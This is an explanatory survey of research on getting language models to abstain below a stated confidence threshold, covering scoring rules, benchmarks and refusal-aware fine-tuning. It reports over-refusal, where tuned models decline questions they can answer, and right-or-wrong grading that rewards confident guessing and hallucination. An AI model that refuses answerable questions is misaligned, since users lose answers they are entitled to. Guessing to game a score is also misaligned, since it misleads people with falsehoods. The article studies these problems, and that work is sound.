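# Training language models to follow a stated confidence threshold for answering

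## What a stated confidence threshold asks a model to do

A large language model will usually answer a factual question even when its answer is unlikely to be right. A prompt can limit this by stating a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 80%, for example, the model should answer only if its answer has more than an 80% chance of being correct, and should otherwise reply "I don't know". Developers train models to follow such thresholds to reduce hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods presented as fact, and to let users choose how much risk of error to accept.

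*Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proposes adding a short statement to each test question. The statement begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then gives the scoring. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. The confidence threshold t is at least 0 and less than 1. At t = 0.5 a mistake loses 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it loses 9.

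### The decision rule

Let q be the probability that the model's answer to a particular question is correct. If the model answers, it gains 1 point with probability q and loses t/(1 − t) points with probability 1 − q, so the expected number of points is

$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t}.$$

(Putting both terms over 1 − t cancels the products of q and t.) The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends only on whether q is larger than t. Abstaining, or declining to answer, always earns 0. The model therefore does best by answering when q is above t and abstaining when q is below t. When q equals t, the choice makes no difference.

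For a question with q = 0.7, an answer at t = 0.5 is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 points on average, so the model should answer. At t = 0.9, the penalty for a mistake rises from 1 point to 9. The same answer is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points on average, so the model should say "I don't know", even though q has not changed.

A prompt can give the price instead of the threshold. Write λ for the error penalty, the points lost for a wrong answer when a right one earns 1 and an abstention 0. Then λ = t/(1 − t), and solving for t gives t = λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 implies a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 4 implies 0.8, and a penalty of 9 implies 0.9. The scale stretches towards the top: going from 0.9 to 0.99 takes the penalty from 9 to 99. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. That is a slip, since the formula gives 3.)

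Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) express the threshold in a third way in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns t points and a mistake earns nothing. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the scores in the penalty version, 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), without changing which choice has the higher expected score. They prefer this form because the incentive is easier to see. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a guess is worth making only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

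No single value of t suits every question, because the harm of an error depends on how someone will use the answer. A made-up capacity limit for an elevator may do far more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym. The harm can differ even for the same question. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) give the example of a birthday, where a wrong date is harmless in idle conversation but dangerous when a hospital needs it to verify a patient's treatment. A model cannot always infer such stakes from the question, which is the reason for stating them in the prompt.

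### The ancestor: Chow's reject rule

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best policy for a pattern-recognition system that may refuse to classify an input, and worked out how its error rate and its rejection rate trade off. In the modern statement by Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, each misclassification has a cost and each rejection has a fixed cost ε. The best system picks the label with the lowest expected cost, and rejects the input if even that cost exceeds ε. Suppose a mistake costs 1 and a right answer costs nothing. The expected cost of answering is then 1 − q, so the system should answer when q is greater than 1 − ε. Call 1 − ε the threshold t, and this is the rule derived above. (The scoring is the same too. Turn Chow's costs into negative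 points, add 1 to everything, and a right answer earns 1, a rejection t and a mistake 0.)

In Chow's setting, an engineer fixes ε and builds the classifier around it. Kalai and colleagues point out that error penalties have traditionally been applied during scoring and left out of the model's input. With a language model, the prompt can state the penalty along with the question, so whoever writes the prompt can in principle set a different penalty each time without changing the model.

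The systems also differ in how they are built. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field that grew out of Chow's work, describes every system with a reject option as a predictor, which produces answers, and a rejector, which decides whether to let them through. The rejector may be a separate stage that examines the predictor's confidence score, and it then depends heavily on the quality of that score. Or one model may do both jobs and treat rejection as one more possible output, as a language model does when it writes "I don't know" itself. Training can then improve answering and abstaining together, but each affects the other, and nobody can inspect the rejector on its own.

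### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Most tests of language models, and much of their training, use a simpler score that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including abstentions. This is the case t = 0. A guess then has an expected score of q and an abstention scores 0, so guessing is never worse than abstaining and is better whenever there is any chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an announcement that accompanied the preprint of the same title, gives the example of a stranger's birthday. A blind guess has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point that "I don't know" can't earn. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best choice if a finite list of plausible responses contains a correct one, because at least one response on the list must then have a positive chance of being correct.

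The effect is visible in published results. *Measuring short-form factuality* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. OpenAI compared two of its models on these questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. If only correct answers count, o4-mini leads by two points. If each incorrect answer also loses a point, the scores per 100 questions are −51 for o4-mini and −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

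Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. School examinations have faced the same problem for longer. Their preprint lists several that deduct, or once deducted, points for wrong answers, including India's engineering and medical entrance tests and earlier versions of the American SAT. In each case, the instructions stated the penalty.

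### The proposal for open rubrics

The preprint already recommended that test-makers state the threshold in the prompts of benchmarks that developers care about, instead of in separate hallucination tests. The *Nature* version adds experiments and introduces the term "open rubric" for any question that makes clear to the test-taker how errors and abstentions are scored.

One of these tested a pair of small models like the two above. When the models weren't told how answers would be scored, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and o4-mini answered 20.6%. The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% and o4-mini stayed at about 20%. GPT-5-mini had seemed to know less only because it had been declining to guess. But its abstention rate fell by about 62 percentage points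 while its rate of correct answers rose by only about 6, so roughly one in eleven of the new guesses was correct.

A larger experiment tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. In this method, a model answers the question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, the system replies "I don't know". The experiment covered Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the prompt did not state the scoring, the method lowered plain accuracy for all four models, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.49 to 0.36 for Grok 4, for example. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the method raised all four models' scores by 0.03 to 0.12 points per question. It also raised plain accuracy slightly when the prompt stated that there was no penalty.

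The gain at zero penalty comes from choosing between two answers and has nothing to do with abstention. With no penalty there is no reason to abstain, so the researchers swapped in a different procedure that picks the better of the two answers. The comparison is fair in that a system can only switch procedures if the prompt states the scoring. A hidden penalty of 1 also favoured the method for all four models, so the penalty itself rewards abstaining, even when the prompt doesn't state it. Stating the scoring means that one system no longer has to do badly under one scoring to do well under another.

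Stating the rubric is not enough to make a model follow it. Without the agreement check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so always replying "I don't know" would have scored higher. Other studies have found that ordinary models largely ignore the stated penalty. Kalai and colleagues also concede that people seldom put a confidence threshold in a real prompt, and that classifying every response as right, wrong or an abstention leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

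### Rewards in training

The same arithmetic applies when the score is used to train a model as well as test it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model answers questions, and a program or an answer key marks each answer right or wrong. The usual procedure samples several answers to the same prompt, called a rollout group, with some randomness so that they differ. Training then makes answers that scored better than the rest of their group more likely and answers that scored worse less likely. An answer's advantage is how much better or worse it scored than the rest of its group.

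Suppose a group of eight responses contains two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". Under right-or-wrong rewards, the group averages 0.25 points. The abstention and the mistakes all score 0, which is below average, so training discourages them equally. If each mistake instead loses one point, the average drops to −0.375, and training encourages the abstention because its score of 0 is now above average. The two right answers still score highest, but the seven attempts average −3/7 of a point, which is worse than abstaining. If a group has no right answers, right-or-wrong rewards give every response the same score, so training favors none of them. With a penalty for mistakes, an abstention in that group scores highest.

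A trainer who always uses the same penalty therefore produces a fixed-penalty model, which has one built-in threshold whatever the prompt says. For the model to learn to follow the stated threshold t, the reward has to change with t.

### The measures, on 100 questions

Several easily confused quantities describe how well a model abstains. To illustrate them, suppose a model faces 100 questions in five batches of twenty. Its internal estimate of q is the same for every question within a batch, and is 0.95, 0.85, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05 across the five batches. If it had to answer every question, it would get 19, 17, 12, 6 and 1 right in the respective batches, or 55 in all, so its forced accuracy is 55%. The table gives the results when the model follows the stated threshold exactly.

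| Threshold t | Penalty λ | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Coverage | Accuracy among answered questions | Wrong-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 55 | 45 | 0 | 100% | 55% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 48 | 12 | 40 | 60% | 80% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 36 | 4 | 60 | 40% | 90% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 1 | 80 | 20% | 95% | 1% |

Coverage is the share of all questions that the model answers. Accuracy among answered questions is the number of right answers divided by the number of answers given, so it leaves out abstentions. The wrong-answer rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all questions, and most studies in this field treat it as the hallucination rate. It can fall simply because the model answers fewer questions, and a model that never answers has a wrong-answer rate of zero. Abstaining also loses right answers. At t = 0.9, the model abstains on 36 questions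 that it would have got right. This is called over-refusal, and some of it is unavoidable because a question with q = 0.85 falls below the threshold even though the model would usually get it right.

The threshold applies to each question, not to average accuracy. At t = 0.8 the model could answer 60 questions instead of 40, and 80% of its answers would still be right. But the 20 extra questions have a q of only 0.6, so answering them would lower the total score from 20 points to 0. If a model follows the rule and its estimates are correct, its accuracy on the questions it answers should be above t, as it is in every row. A user might instead want the highest coverage that keeps average accuracy at 80%. Franc and colleagues prove that the best policy for that goal is also a cut-off on the expected loss of each answer, but at a different value.

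Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The model in the example is perfectly calibrated: of the twenty questions to which it gives 0.85, it gets 17 right. Discrimination is the ability to tell the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. A model can have either without the other. Suppose the model assigned 0.55 to all 100 questions. It would still be perfectly calibrated, since it gets 55 right, but it could only answer everything or nothing. At t = 0.5 it would answer everything and get 45 wrong. If it instead ranked the batches correctly but inflated its estimates to 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.7, its discrimination would be as good as in the original example. But at t = 0.9 it would answer 80 questions, get 26 wrong and score −180 points.

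Kalai and colleagues warn against using calibration error to measure hallucination, because a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error. Their test of GPT-5-mini gives some evidence that a real model can discriminate between right and wrong answers. About 43% of the answers it chose to give were right, compared with roughly 9% of the additional answers it gave when told to guess.

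### What obedience requires

To follow the instruction, a model needs a usable internal estimate of q, the chance that its answer is correct, though it doesn't have to write the estimate down. Errors in that estimate lead to worse decisions about when to answer. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of classifiers, found that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities it uses are wrong. Language models may start out with a usable estimate. The preprint cites evidence that they are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions right after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text, and that later training can spoil this calibration. A model also doesn't need great ability to estimate its limits. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in that language, while a model that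 knows some Māori has to work out how far its knowledge extends.

The decision to answer also has to change with t, which requires more than abstaining sensibly at one threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that under Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8, once a classifier can tell that a label's probability exceeds 0.8, it makes no difference whether the value is 0.88 or 0.96. A fixed-penalty model likewise only needs to sort questions into two groups. A threshold-conditioned model, which reads t in the prompt and abstains more or less often accordingly, needs a graded confidence estimate for each question, because at t = 0.9 it should answer if the probability is 0.96 but not if it is 0.88.

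An engineer who can adjust the cut-off after seeing results only needs the model to rank questions correctly from safest to riskiest. Franc and colleagues show that a score which preserves this ranking is all the best rejection policy needs. A user who writes "80%" in a prompt can't adjust the cut-off in this way, so the model's confidence has to match how often its answers are correct. Following a stated threshold therefore requires calibration as well as discrimination.

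Suppose a model always answers the same 40 of the 100 questions, as if t were permanently 0.8. At a penalty of 4 it does as well as possible. At a penalty of 1 it scores 32 points, while a model that adjusts to the stated threshold scores 36. At a penalty of 9 it scores 0 instead of 10, and when the prompt invites guesses it gets 36 right instead of 55. *Why language models hallucinate* uses the term behavioral calibration for the policy that is best at every threshold, which is to abstain on exactly those questions whose chance of a correct answer is below the stated threshold. (The preprint has "greater than" instead of "below", plainly by mistake.) Testers can check for it without asking the model for a probability, by posing the same questions at several values of t and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers. The fixed-level model's rates would be the same each time.

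## How models respond to thresholds without special training

The simplest way to make a model follow a threshold would be to put the threshold, or the penalty that implies it, in the prompt without further training. Researchers have tried this on more than two dozen models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Most abstained about equally often whether the penalty for a mistake was one point or a hundred. A few did adjust to the threshold or penalty, usually when the prompt named a percentage or offered points for abstaining.

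### RiskEval: penalties from 0.1 to 100

RiskEval, a test published in January 2026, varies only the error penalty. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told each model the penalty λ, which ranged from 0.1 to 100, and let it reply "ABSTAIN" for 0 points. They also asked for a verbalized confidence, the probability of being right that the model writes next to its answer. These penalties imply thresholds from 0.09 to 0.99, but the prompt never mentioned t, so the model had to work out the threshold from the penalty.

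The ten models included OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-mini and two of Google's Gemini Flash models. The other five have public weights, and two of those reason at length before answering. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (extremely hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and GSM8K (school-level arithmetic problems).

The models' abstention rate and average stated confidence barely changed across the whole range of penalties. Their decisions agreed well with the decision rule up to a penalty of about 5, but at low penalties the rule is to answer most questions, so a model that answers nearly everything would agree with it anyway. From a penalty of 10 upwards, agreement collapsed on the two harder benchmarks.

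Results barely changed with a second prompt, which told the model to decide based on its confidence and to abstain if it was not confident enough. The researchers tried this prompt in case the first had not made clear that the models should use their confidence.

### Applying the rule from outside

Wang and colleagues then stopped letting the models decide when to abstain. They took each model's existing answers and stated confidence, and automatically withheld every answer whose confidence was below the threshold t implied by the penalty λ. To compare results across penalties, they divided each score by 1 + λ, so a right answer earns 1/(1 + λ) and a wrong one loses t. At penalties of 10 or more, the best possible score is therefore at most about 0.09, the worst is close to −1, and a model that always abstains scores 0.

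The table gives the averages over those high penalties for five of the ten models.

| Model | Average stated confidence, Humanity's Last Exam | Own decisions | Rule applied | Own decisions, GPQA Diamond | Rule applied, GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
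| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 0.761 | −0.610 | −0.033 | −0.107 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 0.935 | −0.790 | −0.369 | −0.262 | −0.030 |

All ten models scored higher on both benchmarks when the rule was applied. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. The scores on Humanity's Last Exam support only half of this conclusion. All ten models still scored below zero there with the rule applied, so declining every question would have scored higher. The models that reported the lowest confidence came closest to zero because the rule withheld nearly all of their answers. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence on these questions was off by 58 percentage points on average, which makes it a poor basis for deciding whether to answer.

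GPQA Diamond gives better evidence. GPT-5-mini's confidence was off by only about 9 points there, and applying the rule lifted it slightly above zero, so it kept some answers that were worth giving. Left to itself at the same penalties, it made the decision that its own stated confidence called for on just 16% of the questions. (A model's stated confidence may not match whatever internal estimate it really uses, as the researchers acknowledge. Its behaviour could be more consistent with the latter.)

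On GSM8K, the rule made little difference because the models got most questions right. GPT-5-nano did slightly worse with the rule because it understated its confidence, so the rule withheld correct answers.

### A second sweep, with one exception

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, ran a similar test before training their own models. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Their prompts stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 and asked for the answer that would maximize the expected reward. A control prompt had no penalty.

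On GSM8K, abstention stayed near zero at every penalty. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, the prompt listed "I don't know" as a fifth option. No model chose it in about 70,000 responses, although between 6% and 36% of the answers were wrong. Even a model that gets 96% right loses about three points per question on average if it answers everything and the penalty for each mistake is 100 points.

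GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was the exception. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of the questions with no stated penalty and on 20.8% at a penalty of 100, while DeepSeek-V3 went from 1.6% to 10.9%. These increases were far too small. A penalty of 100 sets the confidence threshold at 99%, yet GPT-4o still answered about four in five questions.

The written reasoning of two DeepSeek models shows two kinds of mistake: answering when unsure and declining an easy problem. On an ambiguous salary problem with a penalty of 5, V3 wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know", added "But if forced to choose...", and then gave a wrong answer. At a penalty of 25, R1's reasoning led it to decline a problem about kittens that only required adding 7, 21 and 12.

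### The arithmetic works when it stands alone

One explanation is that the models can't do the expected-value calculation. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam et al., 2025) tested this with six models from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families. In the high-risk settings, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 4 or 8, which implies thresholds of 0.8 and 0.89. In the low-risk settings, a right answer earned 4 or 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, which implies thresholds of 0.2 and 0.11. Every question had four options, so even a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right and was worth making in the low-risk settings.

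The models refused too rarely when the risk was high, and they still refused some questions when the risk was low. In one extreme setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. On GPQA, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time in this setting.

The researchers then replaced the question with a gamble that had the same payoffs, a choice among four boxes of which one was correct. They phrased it in 100 different ways. In the same extreme setting, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. So they could weigh the payoffs, but mostly failed to do so when they also had to answer a question and judge their own answer.

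Wu and colleagues tried to fix this by using three separate prompts, in which the model answered the question, estimated its confidence, and then decided whether to submit the answer. On GPQA, with a penalty of 8, the average score per question rose from −3.47 to −1.31. Describing the same three steps in a single prompt hardly helped. Reasoning models also needed the separate prompts, which raised o3-mini's score from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23.

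As in RiskEval, these averages on GPQA remained below zero, the score a model would get by refusing every question. On MMLU, a broad set of questions from 57 subjects, the average was just above zero. The three-step method also lowered scores in the low-risk settings, where the models kept refusing questions they should have attempted.

### Models that follow a stated percentage

Results are more favourable in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind and Princeton researchers. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. They had each model answer every question and measured its confidence as the probability it gave to the chosen option, rescaled using other questions so that confidence matched accuracy. They then asked the questions again, telling the model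 to answer if it was more than t confident and otherwise to output "5" to consult an all-knowing model. They varied t from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

All four models in the main analysis, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next 80B, abstained more as the threshold t rose. They also abstained more on questions where their earlier confidence was low, as the rule requires.

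The researchers measured how closely the models followed the threshold by fitting a formula that predicts abstention from the threshold, the model's confidence and the question's difficulty. For a model that follows the rule, one extra point of confidence should offset one extra point of threshold. For Gemma it offset only 0.66 points, so Gemma gave its own confidence too little weight. For GPT-4o it offset 1.80 points, so GPT-4o gave its confidence too much weight, and it also had a strong general tendency to abstain. DeepSeek came closest to the rule, at 1.05 points.

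Even with a factor near 1, a model can switch only gradually from answering to abstaining as the threshold rises. By the fitted formula, the threshold would have to rise by about 109 points, more than the whole scale, to move DeepSeek from a 20% to an 80% chance of abstaining. For GPT-4o, the formula implies that on a question with 70% confidence it would abstain about 29% of the time at a threshold of zero, where it should always answer, and about 91% of the time at a threshold of 100%. Its accuracy among answered questions rose by only about 1.1 points for every 10 points of threshold, so raising the threshold from 50% to 90% would make its answers about four points more accurate.

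Gemma's result also depends on the prompt's wording. With the other models' prompt, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced more than 80% abstention at that threshold, which suggests that the original wording was at fault. Still, the factor of 0.66 comes from a prompt that the researchers chose because Gemma responded to it. The researchers had also left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions in an earlier part of the study.

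The prompt in that earlier part stated no threshold and only told the models to choose "5" if they saw no clearly correct answer. Kumaran and colleagues used it to test whether confidence causes abstention or merely accompanies it. They averaged Gemma's internal activity over 25 questions where it strongly preferred answering to abstaining, and over 25 where that preference was weak. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction. Using a technique called activation steering, they added this direction to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model processed 500 new questions.

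Steering towards low confidence raised abstention from about 28% to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. In a statistical breakdown, shifts in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and a change in how confidence translated into a decision accounted for 26%.

The experiment shows convincingly that something inside Gemma controls abstention, but it is less clear whether that is confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the contrasting questions by the gap between the model's preference for its best answer and its preference for abstaining, so the direction they extracted may partly represent a plain inclination to abstain. The measure of shifted confidence includes the same gap, so it is very close to the decision it is supposed to explain.

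### Paying for abstention

The scoring rules so far all gave zero for abstaining, but *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave points for it. I-CALM is a prompt that asks for a confidence, states the points for each outcome and adds five principles about truthfulness and humility. In its standard form, a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention scores 0.4. Answering has the higher expected score when 2q − 1 is greater than 0.4, so the implied threshold is 0.7. After every abstention, the researchers asked the model for its best guess to check whether it had avoided a mistake or withheld a right answer.

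In one experiment, GPT-5 mini answered questions from PopQA, a benchmark with many obscure facts, while each payoff was multiplied by 100, one at a time. The model was given the confidence request but not the five principles.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Implied threshold | Would-be errors withheld | Right answers kept | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 48.1% | 90.0% | 41.8% |
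| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 40.0% | 94.2% | 44.5% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 47.4% | 90.6% | 42.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never answer | 77.6% | 67.7% | 28.5% |

Judging from the figures, GPT-5 mini answered about 69% of the questions whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 or 100, though the higher penalty should have made it abstain on almost all of them. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 lowered the share answered to about 43%. The model should then have answered no questions, since abstaining scored forty times as much as a correct answer.

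However, at smaller rewards for abstaining, between 0.2 and 0.8, GPT-5 mini did abstain more when a mistake lost 1 point than when it lost nothing. It seems to have responded to the presence of a penalty but only weakly to its size.

Removing parts of the full I-CALM prompt also had large effects. Without the payoffs, coverage rose from 56% to 76%. Without the request to state a confidence, coverage fell from 56% to 25%, and the model withheld many more answers that it would have got right.

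### What could reconcile the results

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. RiskEval and the I-CALM experiments both tested GPT-5 mini, and in both the size of the penalty barely changed the model's behavior. They differ mainly on what happens when the prompt states the same trade-off in another way.

Stating a percentage probably helps, because the model doesn't have to convert λ to t. The best comparison is GPT-4o, which never abstained on MedQA at any penalty and abstained on about a fifth of GPQA at the highest one. When Kumaran and colleagues stated a percentage, its behavior changed across the whole scale. This fits the finding that models can do the payoff arithmetic only when it is their sole task. But the questions also differed, and abstaining in the percentage experiment meant getting help from an oracle, which may have made it more attractive. A percentage also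 isn't always enough, since Gemma didn't respond to the first wording.

Giving credit for abstaining may help for a different reason. In theory, a penalty for wrong answers and a credit for abstaining are interchangeable if they imply the same threshold, but GPT-5 mini clearly responded to them differently. This supports the partial-credit scoring in the *Nature* version of the hallucination paper, but only mildly, because the large effect appeared at an unreasonably high credit, in one model on one benchmark.

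The models ignored the penalty on MedQA but followed the threshold on the adapted SimpleQA questions. Both are multiple choice, so the answer format explains little of the difference. Reasoning before the answer could matter more. Kumaran and colleagues asked for a single digit with no explanation, whereas the two penalty studies with older models had them reason first. A model that has just written out a solution may tend to keep it, as V3 did with the salary problem. None of the experiments isolates the effect of reasoning first.

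Models given identical instructions can answer very different shares of the questions. When Zong and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the PopQA questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B 0.2%. So some models abstain readily when asked in plain words, but they lack a reliable way to abstain by the right amount for a given number. Separating these explanations would require asking the same models the same questions with a percentage, a penalty and a payment that all imply the same threshold, and none of these five studies does that.

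### Newer models and what developers disclose

The newest model in these experiments is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from March 2026. The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested came out in the second half of 2025. These results are therefore weak evidence about the stronger models of late 2026, which may be much better at answering, assessing their confidence and doing the arithmetic all at once.

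It is also hard to know whether any of the tested models were trained on this task. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that developers train their leading reasoning models with reinforcement learning but do not document the reward functions. GPT-5 mini's readiness to abstain could come from a penalty for mistakes during training, from examples of good refusals, or from something else. OpenAI researchers have called for benchmarks to state thresholds, but this does not show whether the company trains its own models to follow them.

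## Fine-tuning on examples relabelled "I don't know"

The simplest way to train a model to abstain, known as refusal-aware tuning, is to show it examples of abstaining on questions it gets wrong. The trainer has the model answer a set of questions with known answers, keeps the answers it got right, and replaces the rest with "I don't know". The trainer then fine-tunes the model on the whole set, continuing its training until it becomes more likely to give the reply attached to each question.

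### R-Tuning

The method goes back to *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023). The researchers argued that ordinary fine-tuning encourages hallucination because it makes a model answer every question, even when the answer depends on facts it never learned in pretraining. Unlike the outline above, their main version keeps the correct answer to every question and adds "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly, or "I am unsure" if it hadn't. The tuned model first answers and then says whether it is sure, and the researchers treat "unsure" as a refusal. They also tried replacing the answer, as most later studies do.

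The R-Tuning paper tuned three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and scored them by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On MMLU, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 after R-Tuning and 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. The smallest model hardly gained, scoring 25.0 instead of 24.2.

Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. On subjects left out of training, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons. It did clearly better with the largest model, but scored 3.5 points lower with LLaMA-7B on ParaRel, a set of factual questions. When models were trained on five datasets together, R-Tuning also beat ordinary fine-tuning on a sixth dataset that the models had not seen.

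The tuned models also refused 87% to 99% of unanswerable questions, such as those with a false premise, while models with ordinary fine-tuning refused at most 35%. This is weaker support for the claim, because detecting a faulty question is a different task from judging whether one's answer to a sound question is right.

### A threshold fixed in the data

Checking one answer per question implicitly sets a confidence threshold of roughly 0.5. Suppose the model can't tell a group of questions apart and gets 60% of them right. Training on the labels teaches it to say "sure" with a probability of about 60% on each question. If it always gives the more likely reply, it will say "sure" on every question in the group. It would switch to "unsure" only if fewer than half of its answers were right.

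A trainer can set a different threshold by sampling several answers to each question and relabelling the question "I don't know" when the share of correct answers falls below a cutoff. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, sampled ten answers and set the cutoff at 0.1, so they relabelled only questions that the model got wrong all ten times. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, also sampled ten but set the cutoff at 1.0, so one wrong answer was enough to relabel a question.

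These cutoffs serve as t, but the trainer applies them before training and they don't appear in the prompt. A user who wanted t = 0.8 would need a newly labelled dataset and a retrained model. Cheng and colleagues trained models this way for a range of cutoffs, and those trained with higher cutoffs declined more questions.

Some versions sort the questions without an answer key. A variant of R-Tuning asks each question ten times and marks the half with the most varied answers as "unsure". It had higher average precision than the original in all six comparisons on ParaRel, but in only two of six on MMLU. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) ranks questions by the average log-probability the model gave the words in its own answer, and relabels a chosen fraction from the bottom of the ranking. Both methods fix the share of questions to decline, so the trainer doesn't know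 what probability of being correct the cutoff corresponds to.

Yang and colleagues also tried keeping all ten samples as separate training examples and replacing only the wrong ones with a refusal. A question the model got right six times appears six times with an answer and four times with "I don't know". On trivia questions, with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this version declined 67.7% of the questions the model could not get right, compared with 47.7% for the version with the 0.1 cutoff. It also declined 15.9% of the questions the original model had answered correctly, compared with 9.9%.

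Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the finer detail in the labels, but part of it could come from a stricter threshold. By the reasoning above, labels in these proportions put the switch from "I don't know" to answering near 0.5, well above 0.1.

### Why tuned models refuse too much

Strict cutoffs cause only some over-refusal. Cheng and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B with a cutoff of 1.0 and tested it on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The tuned model answered 28.6% correctly and 6.0% incorrectly, and declined 65.4%. It declined about 43% of the questions that it had previously answered correctly ten times out of ten, all of which it should answer under the labelling rule.

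Further training on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, raised the share of right answers to 39.3%, but the model then declined fewer of the questions whose answers it didn't know.

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) traces over-refusal to two kinds of conflict in the training data. In a static conflict, two questions with nearly identical internal representations in the model receive opposite labels. The researchers found many such pairs. They argue that a tiny change in the representation can turn a right answer into a wrong one, which changes the label. A model that can't distinguish the two questions may then learn to refuse both.

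A dynamic conflict arises because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer, while the labels still describe the model as it was before. To measure this, the researchers briefly tuned Llama-3-8B on questions it already answered correctly. On MMLU, the model's probability of choosing the right option then rose for 69% of the questions where it had been below 0.5. This figure counts any rise, however small, so "I don't know" may still have been the right label for many of those questions. On TriviaQA, the researchers scored each question by the share of correct answers among ten samples. Only about 12% of the low-scoring questions improved after a tuning run of the same size, so outdated labels seem to be a smaller problem there.

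Their remedy, CRaFT, selects training examples more carefully. It starts with the same brief tuning and discards wrongly answered questions on which the model has improved. From the rest, it keeps the correctly answered questions on which the model is most certain and the wrongly answered ones on which it is least certain. It then tunes the original model on this smaller set, in which four out of five examples are refusals.

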